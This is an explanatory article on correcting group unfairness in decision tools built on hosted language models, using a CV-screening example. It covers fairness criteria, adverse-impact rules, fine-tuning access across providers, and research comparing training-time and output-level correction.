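# Fairness when you cannot retrain the model: hosted foundation models, output-level correction and outside audits

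## Hosted models, group fairness and the three places to intervene

Algorithmic fairness studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently, and how to correct them when they do. Researchers developed most of its methods for organisations that train their own models. Many organisations now rent a large language model instead, a system trained on enormous amounts of text that generates text in reply to text input. The model runs on the provider's servers, and customers use it through a programming interface. They never receive its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A model offered this way is called a hosted model, and the arrangement limits which fairness methods a customer can use.

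Suppose that an employer screens CVs with such a model. In one hiring round, 1,000 people from group A and 500 from group B apply. The tool puts forward 300 applicants from group A (30%) and 105 from group B (21%). The model was not given anyone's group, but CVs contain indirect signs of it. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Caton and Haas (2020), lists occupation, education and CV keywords as possible stand-ins for gender, and zip codes for race. For this reason, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject simply ignoring group membership. The employer needs another way to address the gap, and its options depend on who controls which part of the tool.

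### Provider, vendor and operator

Up to three companies stand behind that list of selected names. The provider trains or serves the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which others build. The vendor sells a decision tool, here the CV screener, which may run on a provider's model. The operator uses the tool to make decisions about people, and in this case the operator is the employer. (EU law has the word "deployer" for the same role.)

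A single application can pass through the employer, the vendor and the provider in seconds. The applicant uploads a CV to the employer's website. The vendor's software combines it with the job description and instructions, and sends this prompt to the provider's servers. The model returns a rating and a few lines of justification. The vendor's software turns the ratings into a ranked list, and the employer decides how far down the list its recruiters will read. The provider controls the weights, the vendor controls the prompt and how ratings become ranks, and the employer controls the cutoff. These roles can also merge. An employer that writes its own prompts is an operator with no vendor, and a provider that sells its own screening product is also a vendor.

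*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a service whose customers, in the simplest case, send text and receive text, usually for a subscription or a fee per use. Customers learn little about the model's architecture, training procedure or training data, and they can neither inspect nor modify the model's internal states. Providers also replace old models with new ones, sometimes at short notice, and the same input can produce different outputs because most language models choose each word fragment partly at random. The 30% and 21% therefore describe one version of one tool in one hiring round. An employer that repeats the count next year will be measuring a different model if the provider has replaced this one.

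### What counts as a fair result

Group fairness requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. People disagree about which statistic. Write G for an applicant's group, Ŷ for the decision (1 if the tool selects the applicant, 0 if it does not) and Y for the fact that the decision tries to anticipate (1 if the applicant would do the job well). Demographic parity concerns selection rates alone:

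P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

This criterion requires members of both groups to have the same probability of selection. The employer's tool fails this test because the probability is 0.30 for one group and 0.21 for the other.

Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity a poor definition of fairness, and repeat two objections from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. An employer could choose carefully within group A and carelessly within group B, and still satisfy it as long as the percentages matched. And if the share of suitable applicants really does differ between the groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect tool, one that selects exactly the people who would do well. Their own proposal is equal opportunity, which compares only the people who merit the good outcome:

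P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This probability is the true positive rate: of the applicants who would do the job well, the share that the tool selects. Equalized odds is stricter. It keeps the condition above and adds the same condition for applicants who would do the job badly, whose selection rate is the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

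A tool that makes no errors passes both tests, no matter how the groups differ. When the positive label is harmful, such as a flag for suspected fraud, the counterpart of equal opportunity is an equal false positive rate, so honest people are equally likely to be flagged whatever their group.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are hard to check in practice because both require Y, which an employer rarely learns for the people it turned away. It may learn how the 405 selected applicants perform if it hires them, but it will learn nothing about the other 1,095. Demographic parity requires only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group.

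All of these measures can be computed without looking inside the model. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, because they depend only on decisions (or scores), group membership and outcomes. This is convenient when the model runs on someone else's servers, but it limits what the measures can reveal. Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations with different causal structures, which people might well judge differently, can produce identical statistics, in which case no oblivious test can tell them apart. The employer can therefore establish from its figures that there is a gap, but not what causes it.

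### The four-fifths rule

In employment, the usual statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. For the CV screener, it is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

The usual benchmark for this number is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with four other federal agencies. Under this rule, the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that works against a group. The employer's tool falls below that threshold, since Group B would have needed 120 selections to reach 0.8, fifteen more than it got, and 150 to reach parity.

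A ratio of 0.70 does not prove unlawful discrimination. An employer can defend a procedure with adverse impact by validating it, which means producing evidence that it picks out people who can do the job. In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, the agencies call the 0.8 threshold a "rule of thumb" and give examples of its failure in both directions. An employer that selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women has a ratio of about 0.67, but the numbers are too small to support a finding. If a ban on applicants with arrest records lets through 90% of Hispanic applicants and 96% of non-Hispanic white applicants, the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would find adverse impact if the figures were based on nationwide data.

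Hence the additional test. A gap smaller than the four-fifths rule requires can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance. The usual level is 0.05: if the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. For the CV screener, the overall selection rate is 405 / 1,500 = 0.27, which gives the difference between the two groups a standard error of

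√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.024

The observed gap of 0.09 is about 3.7 standard errors, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 0.05 level. If the applicant pool were a fifth the size and the selection rates stayed the same, the tool would select 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 21 of 100 from the other. The impact ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. A small employer can therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold without being able to tell reliably whether its tool is at fault.

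The EEOC (2023) published non-binding guidance on how existing law on adverse impact might apply to selection tools that use AI. Disparate-impact liability makes an employer answerable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. But in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of this liability is unconstitutional, and named the Uniform Guidelines as an example. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. The EEOC then put rescinding the guidelines on its agenda, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), in the National Law Review, explains that rescission would leave Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in force, including disparate impact, and that private plaintiffs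 and state agencies could still enforce it. Employers therefore still have reason to know their impact ratios, even if federal agencies stop asking for them.

### Why the measures conflict

It is generally impossible to satisfy every kind of fairness at once, and the best-known conflict involves calibration. A score is the model's estimate of how likely an outcome is. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the applicants with a score of 0.8 turn out to do the job well. Calibration within each group seems a modest requirement, since without it the same score means different things for different groups.

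A score can mean the same thing in two groups and still give good applicants in one group a much worse chance of being selected. For example, an employer might use a score that takes only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The base rate, the share of applicants who would do well, is 50% in group A and 32% in group B. Together with calibration, these base rates fix how many people get each score. Of every 1,000 applicants in group A, 500 score 0.8, of whom 400 would do well, and another 100 good applicants score 0.2. Of every 1,000 in group B, only 200 score 0.8, of whom 160 would do well, and another 160 good applicants score 0.2. If the employer selects everyone who scores 0.8, the true positive rate is 400 / 500 = 80% in group A and 160 / 320 = 50% in group B. The false positive rates are 20% and about 6%.

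The example is artificial, but the problem also arises in practice. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not generally satisfy a criterion equivalent to equalized odds. The exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and a CV screener can't count on either. So somebody has to choose a fairness measure, and no property of the model determines which one to use.

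### Data, objective or outputs

Once an organisation has chosen a fairness measure, it can try to satisfy that measure before, during or after training. Caton and Haas classify the field's technical methods this way, as pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

Pre-processing changes the training data. If past hiring decisions in the data favoured group A, an engineer can rebalance or transform the examples before training the model. This works with any kind of model, but the engineer must be able to access the training data and train the model.

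In-processing, or fairness-constrained training, changes the objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. A fairness-constrained version might minimise

error + λ × |selection rate in group A − selection rate in group B|

where λ sets how much accuracy the trainer will give up for a smaller gap. Only here does the model learn accuracy and fairness together. But someone must be able to modify the objective, and as Caton and Haas remark, that may not always be possible. With a hosted model the objective is in the provider's hands.

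Post-processing, or score correction, leaves the model alone and changes its scores or decisions afterwards, for instance by using a lower cutoff for group B. Caton and Haas consider it suitable for black-box access, where one can only send inputs and see outputs, because it needs only the predictions and each person's group. But setting the correction for equal opportunity or equalized odds also requires data on how scores, groups and true outcomes are related, as Hardt and colleagues make clear. After that, the score and the group are enough to decide each new case. Changing outputs by group may have legal implications.

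The survey dates from 2020, and its scheme has no obvious place for prompts. Language models can take on a new task from instructions and examples in the input, with no change to the weights. An operator or vendor can therefore also intervene after training and before the output, by rewriting the instructions or editing the CV before the model receives it.

### Levels of access

Which of these methods an operator can use depends on what the provider lets it see and change, and this varies a good deal among hosted models. With the most limited access, the operator gets only text. It can ask the model for a rating from 1 to 100, but that number is not guaranteed to behave like a probability. Actual scores usually come from log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible words or word fragments. An operator with access to embeddings, which are lists of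 numbers that represent pieces of text, can use them as input to a small model of its own. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, and for a hosted model it happens on the provider's servers.

| Access | What the operator gets | What it can do about a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's written answer | Count selections by group, change the prompt or the CV, overturn decisions |
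| Scores | A number for each applicant | Also check calibration and move cutoffs |
| Embeddings | A numerical representation of each CV | Train its own small classifier, with a fairness constraint if it wishes |
| Fine-tuning | A version of the model adapted to its examples | Choose the examples, though seldom the objective |
| Weights | The model itself | Use any of the methods, given data, hardware and skill |

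The order is rough because a provider may offer fine-tuning but not scores, or the reverse. Providers can also take access away, as happened when OpenAI ended its fine-tuning service and when log probabilities were withdrawn. Only someone with the weights can freely inspect and retrain the model, and the operator of a hosted model does not have them. An employer that buys through a vendor may have less access than any row of the table describes. Unless its contract provides for more, it sees a ranked list but not the prompt or the model's answer.

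## Why an operator often cannot retrain a hosted model

Fairness-constrained training depends on the weights more than any other method does. It minimises a loss equal to the prediction error plus λ times the difference between groups, so the best model depends on λ. Suppose one possible version of the CV screener has a prediction error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.09 between the groups' selection rates, and another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, their losses are 0.209 and 0.212, so the more accurate version is better. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 0.245 and 0.220, so the version with the smaller gap is better. The losses are equal when λ is about 0.14. Choosing a higher value means accepting one extra error in every hundred decisions to shrink the gap by seven percentage points.

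In practice, training never compares two finished versions. It changes the weights in many small steps, and each step follows the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. Selection rates give no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight shifts the scores slightly and usually carries nobody across the cutoff. Trainers therefore penalise something smoother, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. While group A has the higher average, the gradient of that penalty is

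λ × (average score gradient in group A − average score gradient in group B)

and when group B moves ahead, the sign flips. So each step pushes A's scores down and B's up until the averages meet, and any overshoot produces a push the other way.

### What one training run requires

Retraining a model for fairness requires past cases with known outcomes, a record of each person's group, the ability to compute gradients through the model's weights, computing power, and the right to deploy the retrained model.

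The operator has to supply the cases and the group data, whoever runs the model. The employer has its own past applications, but for most of them the only recorded outcome is a recruiter's decision, and a model trained on those decisions learns to imitate the recruiters. Many employers also lack group data, for reasons a later section covers. A training run also needs many cases, because each step estimates the gap from a batch. A batch of 256 with the example's mix would hold about 171 applicants from group A and 85 from group B. The estimate of the 0.09 gap would then have a standard error of about 0.06, so in some batches it would be close to zero or reversed by chance.

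The other three requirements depend on the provider. To compute a gradient, the training software runs a case through the model and then works backwards from the loss through every layer, which requires the weights. An interface that returns only text or scores does not supply them. The provider can rent out its computing power, but only for the kinds of training it chooses to support. A retrained copy of a proprietary model stays on the provider's servers, so the operator can use it only as long as the provider keeps it running.

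### Two early accounts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022) that most fairness methods retrain the whole model. The cost of computation and storage often rules this out for large models, and customers who use a company's model as a service also lack access to its parameters.

They left the model unchanged and kept the two-part loss, but trained only a "fairness trigger", a fixed string of words or patch of pixels that they attached to every input. To measure the difference between groups, they trained a second network to identify each person's group from the model's prediction. For equalized odds, this network also received the true outcome. The more accurate this network was, the larger the penalty. If it can do no better than chance, the predictions carry no information about the group and the criterion holds.

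Zhang and colleagues argue that the same few words can help with every input because the trigger acts as a false signal of group membership, strong enough to outweigh the real one. One of their triggers for a model that rates comments as toxic was "paul long course parish body". A separate classifier labelled these words Christian with 98% confidence. When the researchers added them to a harmless comment about Muslims, its toxicity rating fell from 0.149 to 0.073. In a second test, on predicting hair colour from photographs of faces, triggers gave bias scores 10.5% and 36.5% lower on the two fairness criteria than a retraining method did, at comparable accuracy.

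These results don't transfer easily to a hosted model. The researchers used BERT and ResNet-18, which are tiny by today's standards, and their main experiments found the triggers using gradients through the model. For models offered as a service, they suggest finding a trigger on a substitute model and applying it to the target. In their main test of this, the two models differed only in the random seed used for training, and an employer has no such near-copy of a commercial language model. They also ran a version on the face data without access to the parameters, which is closer to the employer's situation, but the model was again a small image classifier.

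Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Out of Context* that much of the fairness literature assumes an in-house system whose builders can adjust the model or its training data, which customers of AI services often can't do. The paper sorts these services by how much control the customer keeps. On platforms that build a model automatically from the customer's data, the customer controls the data and a few settings. With ready-made models behind an interface, the customer has little or no control over the model. In fully managed services, where the paper's examples include candidate screening, the provider controls almost everything. Lewicki and colleagues left large language models out of their scope, though they recognised that some of their points might apply to them. The point about control clearly does, because an employer using a vendor's CV screener is a customer of a fully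 managed service.

### What a fine-tuning interface accepts

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider computes the gradients on its own hardware, but the customer still can't write the loss function. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for its interface, lists three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts with correct responses. In direct preference optimisation, it uploads prompts with pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it supplies a grader, which is a program or prompted model that scores the model's answers. Customers can also adjust settings such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data, but the interface has no field for a custom loss function.

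In all three methods, the training signal comes from one example at a time. A gap between groups can't be divided into separate contributions from each example, because the effect of one decision depends on all the others. In the employer's hiring round, with 300 selections from group A, each extra selection from group B narrows the gap by 0.2 percentage points until group B has 150. The 151st selection widens it by the same amount, and you can tell this only from the count, not from the application.

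The grader comes closest to a workaround. As OpenAI's *Graders* explains, a customer can write one as a Python function that receives the model's answer and the matching row of training data and returns a single number. The row can include the applicant's group, so the employer could give extra credit for selecting someone from group B. However, that bonus stays the same after the gap has closed, whereas a true group penalty would reverse. The code has no network access, so it can't look up a running count kept elsewhere. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, but they all judge the same applicant, so they don't provide a comparison between groups. Microsoft offers a Python grader of the same form.

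The employer can correct the gap by hand by training with some bonus, measuring the gap on applications held back from training, then changing the bonus and training again. For demographic parity this is sound in principle, because while group A is ahead, the gap is a sum that adds 1/1,000 for every selection from A and subtracts 1/500 for every selection from B. But each bonus the employer tries requires a full training run. Amazon Web Services (AWS) may allow a better method on Bedrock, its service for hosted models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), customers can run their own grading code as functions on Amazon's cloud. An engineer could perhaps have such a function count selections by group and adjust the bonus during the run, which would approximate a group penalty.

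With supervised fine-tuning, the employer can only change the examples. If it trained on the decisions from its last hiring round, the data would show a 30% success rate for group A and 21% for group B. Adding 64 duplicates of successful applications from group B would bring that group to 169 successes out of 564, or 30%, and the examples would no longer link group to success. This can reduce what the model learns from biased decisions. It doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because the loss doesn't measure the gap between groups in the model's own decisions, and the model keeps associations from its original training. The employer has to measure the model's selection rates and rebalance again if necessary.

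It can also train several versions and keep the fairest one that is accurate enough. Lewicki and colleagues tested a Microsoft service that builds many models from a customer's data and recommends the one that predicts best. On three datasets common in fairness research, the recommended model was often less fair than an alternative with only marginally lower accuracy. In a set of German credit records, the difference between the two models in demographic parity for men and women reached 12%. Google's equivalent service gave customers only the final model, so they could not choose a fairer one. Among fine-tuning services, Bedrock gives access to intermediate copies of the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that OpenAI keeps the copies from the last three passes through the data.

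### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is now closing even this limited form of access. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it did the same for organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which will happen soon for most. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI supported reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions follow on 14 January 2027, so an employer that tunes GPT-4.1 in early January will be able to use the result for less than two weeks. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity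 to keep a retired model. OpenAI recommends that the rest switch to GPT-6 Luna, but its *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, so customers who switch will lose their tuning.

Anthropic's *Glossary* states that the company's interface for its Claude models does not currently offer fine-tuning, and invites interested customers to ask their Anthropic contact. Amazon Bedrock once offered an exception. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability of fine-tuning for Anthropic's smallest model, and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model, and only in one region, Oregon. However, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* records that it had become a legacy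 model on Bedrock in March 2026, which ended new tuning jobs, and that it went out of service in September.

The same rule has closed Meta's Llama models on that list to new jobs, leaving only Amazon's own models. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two models with public weights.

Google and Microsoft allow more tuning. Google's Gemini API for developers has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. But Google's cloud platform offers supervised and preference tuning, according to Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*. The tunable models included Gemini 3.5 Flash by June 2026, if the second-hand account in StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) is right.

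Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own platform, Foundry, and follows its own timetable for fine-tuning. In February 2026 it extended current customers' access to fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog). In May it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though with restricted access (Microsoft, *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning*). OpenAI will shut GPT-5 down on its own service on 11 December 2026.

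An operator can therefore still tune a proprietary model, but usually only one that is older or smaller than the best one it could rent. None of these services is known to let the operator add a group penalty to the loss.

### Open-weight models as the alternative

One objection is that operators don't have to use proprietary models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and an operator that downloads them can compute the gradients needed for retraining and keep the retrained model indefinitely. On this view, an operator that cannot retrain its model should have chosen a different one.

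The reply is largely correct, but an operator using an open model still has the same restricted choice of loss if another company runs the training. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces support for models from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family, DeepSeek and Meta in a service that manages the hardware for customers. The service offers the familiar three methods of training, on correct responses, preference pairs or graded answers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes supervised tuning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

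To use its own loss, the operator has to control the training program, on its own machines or on rented ones. Google's *End-to-end guide* describes the rented case, in which a customer retrains Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, on a cluster in Google's cloud and then serves the retrained model from there. The guide uses an ordinary supervised loss, but an engineer who controls the program can change it. For the CV screener, the program would take the model's probability of answering "yes" as each applicant's score, average the scores by group within each batch, and add λ times the difference between the group averages to the loss.

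The change in the code is small, but training takes a lot of memory. Training every weight with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, the gradients and several running averages. A model with 31 billion parameters therefore needs nearly 500 gigabytes, or at least seven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory for the applications themselves. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less because it trains only a small set of parameters. The weights take up about 62 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and the trainable part adds little.

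Staff are probably a bigger obstacle for most operators. Someone has to prepare the data, choose λ, check that the smaller gap also appears among new applicants, and keep the system running and secure. Many organisations rent a model because they don't employ such people. Retraining may also bring legal duties that would otherwise stay with the provider (discussed in a later section). But the operator gains a model that no provider can retire, so next year's selection rates will come from the same system as this year's.

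An open model small enough to retrain may be much worse than the best hosted model at difficult reasoning but hardly worse at matching CVs to a job description. An employer can check this by running both on past applications and comparing their accuracy and selection rates. If the open model does about as well, the remaining reasons not to retrain are money and staff. An employer that buys a finished screening tool can't make this choice, because the vendor has already picked the model. It can still ask vendors, before it signs a contract, whether they control the weights and whether they have trained with a fairness constraint.

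## The case for building fairness in during training

Retraining a model for fairness takes money and staff that many operators don't have. The main argument for it is that a correction applied afterwards can use only the model's outputs. Suppose the CV screener gives two applicants from group B the same score, although one would do the job well and the other badly. The employer can lower the cutoff for group B and select both, raise it and reject both, or draw lots. It can't pick the better applicant, because the score doesn't reflect the differences between their CVs. Training with a fairness constraint could have preserved those differences in the score, because training uses the whole CV. On this view, an operator that corrects outputs accepts more mistakes than fairness requires.

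### A case where correction leaves only a lottery

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which correction removes all of a model's accuracy. Each person has a group G, an outcome Y and one useful feature X, all equal to 0 or 1, and half of the people have Y = 1. The group matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε and the feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is any number between 0 and 1/4. Both therefore predict the outcome well, but the group is slightly better. Among people with the same outcome, the group and the feature are unrelated.

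Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants, ε is 0.05, and X is the result of a work test.

| Applicants | Would do the job well | Would do it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, passed the test | 855 | 5 |
| Group A, failed the test | 95 | 45 |
| Group B, passed the test | 45 | 95 |
| Group B, failed the test | 5 | 855 |

Training that minimises errors produces a rule that assigns the more common outcome in each row. It selects everyone in group A, including those who failed the test, and rejects everyone in group B, including those who passed. This rule makes 100 errors, the fewest possible, but its decisions depend only on the applicant's group.

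Another rule, selecting whoever passed the test, is both accurate and fair. It makes 200 errors and satisfies equalized odds, because in both groups it selects 90% of the applicants who would do well and 10% of those who would do badly.

No correction can turn the unfair rule into the fair one. Hardt and colleagues' method uses only the model's decision and the person's group, which here are the same information. It cannot distinguish among the 1,000 members of group A, so it can only select a random share p of them and a random share q of group B. The true positive rates are then p and q, and equalized odds requires p = q. Whatever share the employer chooses, it can expect about 1,000 errors in 2,000 decisions, no better than tossing a coin. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, a predictor can be both accurate and fair only if the learning process accounts for fairness.

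### How far the counterexample reaches

The example depends on the model giving only a yes or no. A model that gave the true probability for each row of the table would produce four different scores, 0.99 and 0.68 for group A and 0.32 and 0.006 for group B. With a cutoff of 0.9 for group A and 0.2 for group B, the employer would select exactly the people who passed the test. The corrected rule would then make 200 errors, the same as the fair rule, so the extra 100 errors result from requiring equalized odds, not from correcting the model's output after training.

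Hardt and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If a model's scores are the best possible estimates of the probability, correcting them gives decisions as accurate as any that satisfy equalized odds. Woodworth and colleagues accept that result but find it unsatisfying in practice, because nobody can learn the best possible estimates from a limited number of cases. They also show that scores don't help if the model has left out the relevant information. If the model may use only one input, training will select the group, and the model will score everyone in A at 0.95 and everyone in B at 0.05. Correction again produces a constant, with an average squared error of 0.25, while a fair score based on the test would have an error of 0.09.

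A large language model reads the whole CV, so it is unlikely to be as limited as that. Its scores could still omit something that a fair decision needs. The next section covers work by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt that tested how much this matters in practice.

Correction can seriously harm accuracy only if the model was very unequal to begin with. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a model's true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most α between groups, the best correction adds no more than α to its error rate. With a difference of five percentage points, that is at most five extra errors in every hundred decisions. In their own example, the rates differ by 100 points, so the bound does not limit the added error.

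Their own method doesn't rely on training alone either. It trains a model under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, and then corrects the model's decisions with the other half. The reason is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint on the cases it learned from and violate it on new ones, and they prove that this violation can grow with the complexity of the type of model. The correction step is much less prone to this because it estimates only four numbers, the probability of selection for each combination of decision and group. Language models are extremely flexible, so anyone who trains one with a group penalty has reason to check it on new cases and correct what remains. (A study of the hiring vendor pymetrics, covered in a later section, found remaining disparities in models trained under a fairness constraint.)

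Exact constraints are also hard to compute with. Under an assumption from complexity theory, Woodworth and colleagues prove that even for linear models, finding a nearly optimal fair classifier can take exponential time. They propose a weaker requirement that concerns only correlations between the score, the group and the outcome. For linear models and squared error, correction is then no longer at a disadvantage, because adjusting the best unconstrained model afterwards gives the same result as training with the constraint.

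### A test on toxic comments

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood et al., 2024) is an early comparison of these approaches on a language model. The Google researchers used PaLM 2 S, a smaller version of the company's main 2023 model, to decide whether online comments were toxic. The comments came from Civil Comments Identity, a dataset in which human raters marked toxicity and which groups each comment was about, rather than who wrote it. Because a toxic label is a harm, the fairness criterion was an equal false positive rate across groups, where a false positive was a comment that the model flagged although no rater had considered it toxic.

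They built two kinds of classifier. For the prompt-based one, they asked the model whether a comment was toxic and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", with no training. For the embedding-based one, they used the same prompt but fed the numbers from the model's last layer into a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that they trained on labelled comments.

Both classifiers flagged harmless comments about some religions far more often than others. The prompt-based classifier's false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians, and 1.48 times as high for comments about Jews. Training on labelled data raised these ratios to 2.24 and 1.71. Some minorities had lower false positive rates than the majority group in their category. Relative to that group, the prompt-based classifier's ratio was 1.24 for transgender people and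 1.06 for Black people, but 0.90 for gay and lesbian people and 0.75 for Buddhists.

Atwood and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **Prompts.** They added a request to be as fair as possible, in three versions: a general one, one about comments on religion, and one about comments on the specific group.
- **A training penalty.** They added a term to the loss that grew with the difference between the scores of harmless comments about a group and harmless comments about the majority.
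- **A correction.** They trained a small separate model to adjust the language model's scores. Its loss penalised group differences, and also penalised moving too far from the original decisions.

The correction worked best for the prompt-based classifier. It reduced the gap without a severe loss of performance, measured by how reliably toxic comments scored above harmless ones. The prompts either improved performance but left the gap large, or reduced the gap but worsened performance. With the prompts, the Muslim and Jewish rates were still about 40% above the Christian rate. The training penalty does not apply to this classifier, which involves no training.

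For the embedding-based classifier, the training penalty generally gave the best combination of fairness and performance, followed by the correction and then the prompts. This supports building fairness in during training, but the penalty was applied to the logistic regression, not to PaLM 2, so an operator with access to embeddings could do the same. The result is evidence for building fairness into whichever part of the system learns the task, which doesn't have to be the foundation model.

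The correction was also more powerful than the kind in Woodworth and colleagues' proof. It used the text of the comment as well as the score, and it didn't need to know the group when making a decision. In the hiring example, a correction that used the work test would have had the information the model left out. The theoretical argument against late correction applies to methods that use only the score and the group, but an operator also has the CVs.

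The researchers also trained a correction on PaLM 2 S and applied it to the larger PaLM 2 L. They represented each comment with a small public embedding model, so they needed only scores from PaLM. The correction still made the larger model fairer, but performance fell more than it had on PaLM 2 S. This suggests that an operator's correction may still work after a provider replaces its model, but less well.

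All of this evidence comes from one family of models, one English dataset and a handful of prompts. Atwood and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might respond better to fairness prompts, and that their classifiers were less accurate than the dedicated ones published with the dataset, which would have been the better choice for actual moderation.

### Can a provider do this once for everyone?

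Operators of hosted models can't add a fairness penalty to the foundation model's loss, but providers can, so the case for building fairness in during training is often about what providers should do. If a provider removed the bias from a model once, every operator that rents it would benefit, including small employers with too few applicants to measure a gap between groups reliably.

This assumes that bias in a general model carries over to the tasks people use it for. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, called this the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it on RoBERTa, a language model small enough for them to retrain many times. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and, separately, to detect toxic comments. They measured bias in the original model, for example by comparing how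 strongly it associated "he" and "she" with each occupation. Then they altered the model, fine-tuned it and measured the errors.

Reducing the original bias made little difference. The researchers applied a debiasing method that removes a direction associated with bias from the model's internal representations. At every strength they tried, the fine-tuned model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon's biography as a female surgeon's. Even a version with random weights and no prior training developed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations after training on the biographies (a correlation of 0.93).

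The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's, while a large reduction in the original bias went with a change of only 0.5%. But when Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the disparities hardly changed. This suggests that duplicating successful applications from group B may not close an employer's gap.

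The original training also had an effect. When the researchers deleted every mention of certain identity terms from the toxicity data, the pre-trained model kept its biases about those terms, while a model without pre-training lost them. The pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. A model can therefore keep what it learned from the provider's data when the operator's data contains nothing to replace it.

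Another upstream intervention has had more success. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a model with a penalty on bias in one or more tasks, replaced its final layer and then fine-tuned it on a new task without the penalty. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the new task. Their experiments covered hate speech, toxicity, occupation prediction and working out whom a pronoun refers to. A provider could train this way on common decisions such as hiring and lending, using group labels and known outcomes. It would still have to choose a fairness measure for customers with different duties and applicants. A later section covers the argument that no general-purpose model can be fair everywhere.

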